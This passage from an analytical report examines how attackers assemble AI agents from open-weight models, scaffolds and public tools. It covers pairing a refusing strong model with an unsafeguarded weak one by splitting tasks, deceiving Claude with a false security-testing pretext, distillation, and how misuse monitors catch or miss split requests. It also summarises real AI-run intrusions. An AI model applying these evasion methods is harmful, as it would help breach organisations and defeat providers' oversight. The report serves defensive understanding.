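Part of the 40 per cent comes from how the study counts successes. The original agent had one attempt at each puzzle, while the improved agent could have several. If every puzzle had the same 58 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt, two independent attempts would solve 82 per cent. Real puzzles differ, and the agent fails some every time, so two attempts would solve fewer. But the result is best understood as a measure of what an attacker gains from retrying. When the agent had only one attempt, the gains within this budget were smaller.

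The puzzles were also easy by professional standards, and $36 might not help as much against a defended network. Still, the study shows that a safety test that allows one attempt with the original scaffold can considerably understate what a patient user can get a cheap open-weight agent to do.

### One model in several scaffolds

More recent comparisons hold the model fixed and change only the scaffold. METR tested whether its simple scaffolds were understating models' abilities, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, and compared their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time.

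METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR cautions that its versions of the two commercial scaffolds were still rough, and that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas in its tests the agent works without human input.

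Other studies also found that the choice among good scaffolds affects the tokens or time an agent uses more than the quality of its work. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the share of programming tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested three open-source scaffolds on investment banking work with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on time, and no scaffold was consistently best.

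Older models depended more on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected results from tests of software repair. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent depending on the scaffold, a range of 15.6 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and some of that gap may come from the difference between the two versions. Upgrading the model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 within a single scaffold raised the score from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent.

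*ReCreate* (2026) also used GPT-4o, running it in five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software faults. GPT-4o solved 147 faults with the best scaffold, 184 with at least one of the five, and only 52 with every one. *ReCreate* counts the 37 faults that only the other scaffolds solved as potential gains from a better scaffold. Some of these were probably solved by luck, because five runs of the same scaffold would also solve more faults in total than one run.

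Some recent comparisons have found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in a scaffold made for software repair and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace that ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

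These results are compatible with METR's if an unsuitable scaffold can make a good model perform badly, while an elaborate scaffold adds little to a simple one that works. METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonable choices for programming, whereas the leaderboard compared a specialised scaffold with a general one. Adding features doesn't reliably help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports one case in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised the success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

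In their joint study, AISI and Irregular could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but they found that newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones in the same type of scaffold. At least some of the improvement must therefore come from the models.

An amateur can therefore probably get most of a current model's ability from a simple public scaffold, provided that the scaffold suits the task. This makes assembly easy, but it also means that most of the agent's ability comes from an organised programme, the company that trained the model. Ukrainian drone developers had to collect footage and test their software at the front before a free vision model was much use to them. Someone who downloads a language model gets the results of that kind of work along with the weights.

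But most of these comparisons used closed models. Open-weight models are somewhat weaker, so a good scaffold may help them a little more, as it did with GPT-4o.

### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

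The lag in days grows between releases even if nothing else changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed by the time of the comparison. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Estimates vary with the kind of test:

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
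|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI based its general estimate of the lag on the average since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. The two general indexes therefore show no clear sign that the lag is shrinking.

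Open-weight models lag further behind in security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's security index. A few months earlier, AISI had found a narrower gap for GLM-5.2, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in security when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

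Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data.

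Long tasks also seem to widen the gap. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow security tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks, although it considers the second figure weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks. A wider gap on long tasks would be expected, since a small difference in reliability per step adds up over many steps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. At that ratio, if the best closed model has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model has the same chance on a task of about 7 hours.

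Lower prices make up for some of this. At the developers' own prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is cheaper than Opus and came out seven months before DeepSeek's. The extra runs would also be of little use if they all stopped at the same step.

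The strongest open-weight models are also far too large for an ordinary computer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent that hardware or pay a company to run the model, and either leaves a record. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone who wants to avoid leaving a record outside their home may therefore be closer to a year behind the best models than three months.

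### Removing hacking material before release

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a developer who wants to limit misuse has to do much of that work before releasing the model. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company announced the measure when it introduced the model in October, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

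Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The filtering reduced that increase by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the increase must have come from something other than the material Moonshot removed, probably general improvements in programming and in working as an agent. A developer can't filter those out without making the model worse at the work its customers want it to do.

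Filtering looks more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The chance of completing five tasks in a row, each as hard as those in the test, would fall from about 61 to 35 per cent. But if each task could be tried a second time, independently of the first, the filtered model would succeed at 96 per cent of tasks, more than the unfiltered model does in one attempt. Filtering is therefore likely to help most where an attacker gets only one attempt.

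Maier writes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering probably left whatever the base model had already learned about hacking. Someone with the weights could also try to retrain the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The cost for such a large model is unclear, but Wei and colleagues improved a much smaller one with 33 examples.

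## Combining models that are each judged safe

Moonshot filtered the training data of one model, and developers also mostly test and restrict their models one at a time, but an attacker can use several. A capable closed model refuses most harmful requests, while an open-weight model with its safeguards removed complies but may lack the skill to carry them out. Testers could reasonably judge each model safe for these reasons and still miss what an attacker could do by combining them.

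### An invented example

In an example with invented probabilities, a harmful task has a hard part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly harmful. A strong model could do the whole task 85 per cent of the time, but it refuses 19 out of 20 such requests, so it succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. A weak model never refuses. It manages the hard part 10 per cent of the time and the easy part 80 per cent, so it completes the task 8 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8). If testers accept any model that succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time, both pass.

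An attacker who can separate the two parts gives the hard one to the strong model, which solves it 90 per cent of the time. The weak model solves the other part 80 per cent of the time, so the pair succeeds 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The strong model's uplift is 64 percentage points, although it scored only 4 per cent when tested alone.

If the hard part reveals its purpose, the strong model also refuses it 19 times out of 20, and the weak model has to attempt it instead. The pair then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.72 + 0.95 × 0.08), only 3 percentage points more than the weak model alone. The result is similar if the hard part has several pieces and only one reveals the purpose, because the weak model usually has to attempt that piece and usually fails, however well the strong model does the others.

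### The 2024 experiments

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early test of the idea, using models that are long out of date. It paired strong models, from Anthropic's Claude 3 family and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, with weak open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Stable Diffusion families. The four tasks were writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and composing tweets to turn particular people against a politician. In each pair, the strong model did only work that looked harmless.

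| Task | Pair | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 43% |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral 8x7B | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Explicit images, yoga on a beach | DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion | 1% | 12% | 54% |

Most of the models also did the task in separate parts alone, and the table gives the better of their two results. Most of the gain must therefore come from using two different models rather than from splitting the task. For the tweets, pairing Claude 3 Opus with Mistral 7B helped more when the same tweets had to work on two people instead of one.

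Jones and colleagues found that success rises as either model improves, so they expected the risk to grow. Their results for flawed code support this pattern better for the weak model than for the strong one. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model, moving from the smallest Llama 2 to the largest raised success from 10 to 43 per cent. With the largest Llama 2 as the weak model, moving from the smallest Claude 3 model to the largest raised it only from 39 to 43 per cent, which could be chance. The middle-sized Llama 2 was an exception to the pattern, as it did worse than the smallest with every partner.

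The tests were fairly artificial. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the answers and simulated the people reading the tweets. A later benchmark paper noted that newer strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet don't refuse the example tasks. This is a more basic problem, because an attacker doesn't need a weak model if the strong one will do the whole job.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

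*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from an explicit threat model. The attacker runs a weak model without safeguards and has access to a strong model with them. The attacker wants to complete a harmful task without being refused or noticed. The defender is the strong model's provider, which can see everything the attacker asks from one account.

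To measure uplift under this threat model, the benchmark needed questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and a strong model without safeguards could answer. Only about 1 per cent of the candidate questions met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. The benchmark also included 15 in cybersecurity.

GPT-5 got 1.3 per cent of the biology questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the pair got 50.6 per cent right. The best jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's refusals by rewording or disguising the request) reached 18.7 per cent. Pairing helped less with models that refused fewer questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7 per cent right when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than splitting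 did.

The jump from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent makes the uplift look larger than it was, because a model that refuses scores below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Brown and colleagues (2025) define uplift as the gain over the weak model alone, which scored close to chance, so GPT-5 added about 25 points. When Qwen split the questions and answered every part itself, it scored roughly 28 to 33 per cent, which would put GPT-5's contribution nearer 20 points. The gains in cybersecurity were smaller, partly because models refused fewer of those questions.

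Answering a multiple-choice question correctly also falls far short of building a working weapon. The benchmark counts an answer as right if several strong models agreed on it, so some answers counted as right may be wrong.

### When a partner adds little

Many harmful tasks do not split cleanly. Even in the benchmark, GPT-5 answered only 48.3 per cent of the smaller questions, so splitting often failed to get past its refusals. Splitting also lowered the score on questions that strong models were willing to answer directly, presumably because the parts lose some of the context.

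Computer work seems easier to split up than most work. In a later study with the same first author, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone. It solved 37 to 40 per cent when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2 that were not told the overall aim. Here the weaker model had to plan the work as well as finish it. But the exercises ran on isolated machines and required only digital work, unlike an attack that needs explosives or fissile material.

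Another objection is that the weaker model may soon need no help. Zhang notes that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Brown and colleagues (2025) also tried larger open models on their biology questions. Qwen3-235B got 73 per cent right both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85 per cent with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34 to 71 per cent with GPT-5's help, but it had refused many of the questions when asked directly, so part of the gain came from getting round its own safeguards.

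These results are unsurprising, because the benchmark selected questions that much weaker models got wrong. Harder questions would probably let a strong partner contribute more. In the invented example, if the weak model improved from 10 to 70 per cent on the hard part, it would complete the task alone 56 per cent of the time, and the partner would add only 16 points. The danger would be greater than before, but an ordinary test of the weak model would reveal it.

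Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so much of the benefit an attacker gets from combining the two is having a capability some months before an open model has it alone. A closed model could remain useful to the attacker for longer if its provider runs it on faster hardware or gives it better tools.

### Training an open model on a safeguarded one's outputs

Training one model on another's outputs can also make a combination permanent. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on harmless answers from safeguarded models, then tested the trained models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. A model trained this way works alone, so the safeguarded model's provider cannot see how the trained model is later used.

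The researchers measured how much of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted strong model the training closed. For example, if the open model scored 1, the strong one 3 and the trained one 2, the training would have closed half the gap. Llama 3.3 70B closed about 39 per cent of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it closed 71 per cent of the same gap, which is measured against the older and weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained models did not match the best closed models of the time.

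Safeguards on the closed model gave only partial protection. Training on harmful answers closed 51 per cent of the gap and training on harmless ones closed 34 per cent, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. Switching to answers from the newer closed model more than made up for that loss. Answers from more distant subjects helped the attacker much less, which suggests that a provider might get useful protection by restricting a fairly narrow area. Doing so would also deny legitimate users answers that are harmless in themselves.

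These findings come from eight tasks graded by another AI model. Human experts checked four of the tasks and agreed with the grader's preferences 88 per cent of the time. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, so the results show only that the written answers improved.

### Detecting a task spread over many requests

A provider may recognise a harmful task from a user's combined requests even when no single request reveals it. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that keeps the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and judges them together. They measured the chance that it rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, using the history raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86.

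That is a clear improvement, but most users are harmless, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. If one request in 100 is harmful and the provider wants to catch 90 per cent of misuse, 13 per cent of this defence's alarms are correct, compared with 1.5 per cent when each request is judged separately. A provider could reasonably have staff review these alarms, but if it banned every user who triggered one, about seven in eight bans would be mistakes.

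Monitors also have trouble with timing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. The better monitors scored 0.95 at telling whether a conversation contained a harmful task split into parts, but all of them were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment. A late alarm is of little use if the agent has already sent stolen data to the attacker.

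One account's history is also incomplete if the attacker uses several accounts. Brown and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and examines a group when enough suspicion accumulates. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks, compared with 75 per cent for a monitor that examined each conversation separately. Both wrongly refused around 3 per cent of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 66 per cent and the ordinary monitor 55 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a hypothetical service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse around 150,000 of them. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues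 conclude that the method helps but does not solve the problem.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar search of wider traffic for related requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about stopping attackers whose identities a provider cannot connect. They conclude that defences need reliable identity checks, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

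Linking requests is even harder across companies because each provider sees only its own traffic, though providers do share some information. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers that were using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic used network addresses and other metadata, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors. But those accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 each. In the 2025 benchmark, the attacker could send the strong model at most 12 requests per question, which would leave far less evidence to match.

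The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies, which include leading AI developers, now share jailbreaks, information about possible attackers and technical signs of cyber threats. The Forum also plans to try this with non-member companies. The report's examples do not include users' request histories, and pooling those would raise privacy concerns.

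## Assembled agents in real cyberattacks

Since November 2025, AI developers, security companies and governments have published details of real intrusions in which attackers gave a language model hacking tools and let it work through many steps of the attack. Most of these tools come from penetration testing, in which an organisation allows specialists to break into its systems to find weaknesses it can fix. Many are free, and they work just as well on systems whose owners have not given permission.

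### A state-linked campaign run with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first such case to become public. The company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), explains how the group assembled its agent. The group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a free operating system for security work, and connected open-source penetration-testing tools to it, so that Claude could run the tools itself instead of suggesting commands to a person.

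All of those parts were free or for sale. The group added a list of targets and the scaffold that joined the parts, and falsely told Claude that it was a security firm carrying out defensive tests. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

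The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Inside one victim's network, Claude found internal systems, collected login keys, used them to reach other systems, and packed up tens of thousands of records. A person directed the final download.

If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But their share of the work is a poor measure of their control. In this campaign, people chose the victims and decided which data to take, decisions that require few actions.

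GTG-1002 had state backing, so it counts as an organised programme, like Ukraine's Army of Drones. But its parts were all available to non-state groups too, and other attackers soon used similar ones.

### HexStrike, Strix and a memory system

In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a suspected China-linked attacker who used two public frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. These frameworks are ready-made scaffolds that come with hacking tools or connections to them.

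The attacker ran HexStrike with Graphiti, a memory system that records facts and how they change over time. This let the agent keep an up-to-date picture of the target's systems and use it to choose its next tool. Strix divides the work among several agents, which look for weaknesses and check that they are real. Joining HexStrike to Graphiti was the attacker's main visible contribution. Google thought the combination needed little human oversight, but it described only reconnaissance and checking, with no confirmed break-in.

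Google also reported its first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to attack many organisations at once, but Google found the flaw first and may have stopped them. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. AI helped to make one component of the attack, and people would still have had to do the rest.

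### One person with DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

The best-documented example of improvised assembly comes from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which studied a Chinese-speaking operator based in Zhuhai who seemed to attack whatever looked vulnerable. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes the operator's set-up as assembled from off-the-shelf parts and dates Unit 42's analysis to 30 July 2026.

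The agent combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold. It also used exploit code that other people had published and a search engine for internet-connected systems. The operator wrote a few extra instructions and tools, hid some of the traffic behind other servers, and controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram.

Unit 42 recovered the log of a session from 7 May and found only one instruction from the operator in it. The agent picked a recently published flaw, listed 84 installations of the affected program and found one that looked vulnerable. The attack failed because the exploit depended on settings that the target didn't have. The agent then compared ten families of products and chose another program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. None of the three could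 be exploited, because they lacked a page that anyone could use without logging in, which the exploit required.

The operator did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. The agent achieved none of these 14 confirmed successes, which amount to about 3 per cent of the more than 460 targets attempted. The true number may be higher, since the operator had deleted a list of other targets.

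Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin, because systems with weaker settings would have been open to the same attack. This is probably true, but it applies to most failed attacks. Unit 42 also credits the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", which looks exaggerated. The agent listed 84 installations of one program and sampled about 100 of another. At ten minutes each, a person could check these in around 31 hours, and an ordinary script could do much of the work.

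The agent also exposed the operation. When the operator asked it over Telegram to share some files, it made the whole home directory public, including passwords for AI services, target lists and its own logs.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the operator used the company's online service, so DeepSeek could have seen the requests and blocked them. OpenAI refused some of the operator's requests and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. The operator seems to have chosen DeepSeek's models because they were permissive, rather than because they could be run privately.

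### The attack on Taiwanese government systems

In July 2026, attackers broke into Taiwanese government systems with an agent based on two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operator added decision-making software that could coordinate up to eight sub-agents at a time. The sub-agents found and mapped 21 connected systems behind a government portal, using information that the portal exposed to the public.

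Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the attackers compromised at least 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. The intrusion took four days. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* adds that the attackers went on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. (It also says that they used eight AI models, probably through confusion with the eight sub-agents, which could all have run on the same model.)

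Accounts differ on how much of the work people did. Security Buzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* reports that the Israeli security company Dream discovered the campaign through a 160-megabyte archive of the agents' logs and took the operation to be fully autonomous. Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry instead described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. The agents' logs would show little of what a person did at another keyboard, so the ministry's description seems safer.

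It is also unclear who was responsible. TechRadar attributes the attack to Chinese hackers, but the ministry mentioned only an "overseas source". Someone else could have built something similar with the same public software, so the components do little to identify the attacker.

### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

By autumn 2026, attackers could use ready-made frameworks that handled most of the assembly. The most popular was ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several agents, which need very little further help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August.

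ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user has to connect one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap, capable, and showed no sign of refusing work presented as penetration testing.

Attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised customers of a cloud backup service and through them gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first examining the target.

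The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers.

The largest known campaign began nine days after the withdrawal. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group active since 2021. In 11 days, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A person directed the agents, which shared what they found and changed course when something blocked them. CrowdStrike counted organisations attacked, and the number of successful break-ins may be much lower.

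In one intrusion, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. At the rates in AISI's network tests, this would have cost around $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and nearly $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.5. VAPOR PANDA may have used a different DeepSeek model and mix of tokens, but the order of magnitude suggests money did not limit its planning.

Other frameworks have spread too. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google saw attackers use CAIRN in intrusions on targets including the US aerospace sector, and use a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Scanning is an early step in an attack, so the PentAGI case is much weaker evidence of harm than the thefts in South Korea. On 2 December, Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) named CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX as key tools for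 attackers.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. This is largely because a developer does most of the assembly instead of the attacker. Somebody who connects a DeepSeek account to ARTEX has joined only two components. This can still count as improvised assembly if the attacker has no programme of their own, but ARTEX is software for breaking into computers, so it is hardly an ordinary commercial component.

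Some attackers still write the scaffold themselves. One criminal hijacked an organisation's cloud computers and used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google thought this speed and scale had usually required a larger group with more resources. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes SecFlow, a home-made framework that turned short objectives into tasks for agents running on Claude, Qwen and other models.

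### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. The researchers found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on an exposed server (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). When a software maker publishes an update, exploit_agent works out which flaw the update fixes, writes an exploit and tries it on systems that have not yet installed the update.

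The system used several agents and a mix of leading commercial models and locally run ones. Its operator wrote, or at least configured, the framework and left comments in Russian. Google did not name a group or a state. Data on the server pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

It is hard to tell how much exploit_agent achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, but some of it may have come from ordinary scripts, also on the server, for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

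The description "end to end" may also be too broad. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers could "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers getting in but not necessarily searching the victim's network and choosing what to steal. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026) reports that Google expected simple attacks with little or no human involvement to appear within three months, and complex ones within six. That forecast would be odd if a complete attack of this kind had already happened. Automated break-ins followed by some human work would fit both statements.

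Whether exploit_agent was the first also depends on the definition. Dream's researchers had already described the attack on Taiwan as autonomous, and an OpenAI agent had broken into the development platform Hugging Face that summer. Google's case was new because the system could begin another attack whenever an update appeared, without a person choosing the flaw.

### Orchestration and technical skill

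Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration, meaning how an attacker gets AI to link the stages of an attack, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other accounts banned for this reason because Anthropic didn't have enough detail about what those accounts did.

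They sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 reflect actual or potential impact. Tools that can automate actions add to the model's part of the score. Claude itself graded the attackers' skill, based on their requests and use of tools.

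Skill was a weak predictor of the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it statistically accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of methods an attacker used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Access to an agent did not distinguish the attackers from one another either, as 80 per cent of them had misused Claude Code.

The tasks they gave Claude were more informative. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or getting from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most of the others used Claude mainly to prepare, for example by writing malicious software, which 67 per cent of them did.

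The direct evidence for orchestration comes mostly from one actor, GTG-1002. It scored the maximum of 100 although it used only 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to its scaffold, which let Claude carry out many stages in a row. This is plausible, but the group also had state backing and skilled staff, and we can't tell from a single case which of these mattered most.

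The correlation with skill may also be weak because the score is meant to measure how much AI helped, and an expert may need less help than a beginner. Skill could therefore greatly affect the damage an attacker does but have little to do with the score. The sample also contains only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled attackers may be better at avoiding getting caught.

Guru and colleagues write that scaffolding "will become" the differentiator, but elsewhere that orchestration has already replaced skill as the dividing line. Their data support the forecast better. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, partly because more low- and mid-skill attackers used Claude inside live networks, although better detection may also have contributed. Building a scaffold like GTG-1002's took skill in 2025,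 but ARTEX gave a similar one to anyone who could download it, so orchestration may soon stop separating attackers too.

### Noise, broken exploits and familiar weaknesses

The frameworks are easier to notice than a careful human intruder. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's judgement that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. The FBI agrees that ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but warns that an attack may be over before anyone responds. A three-hour intrusion can finish overnight, before staff read the alert in the morning.

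Ordinary security software stopped some of these attacks. In intrusions the FBI describes, security software on the victims' machines blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control the network. VAPOR PANDA's agents avoided machines with such software, which helps an attacker only if some machines in the network lack it.

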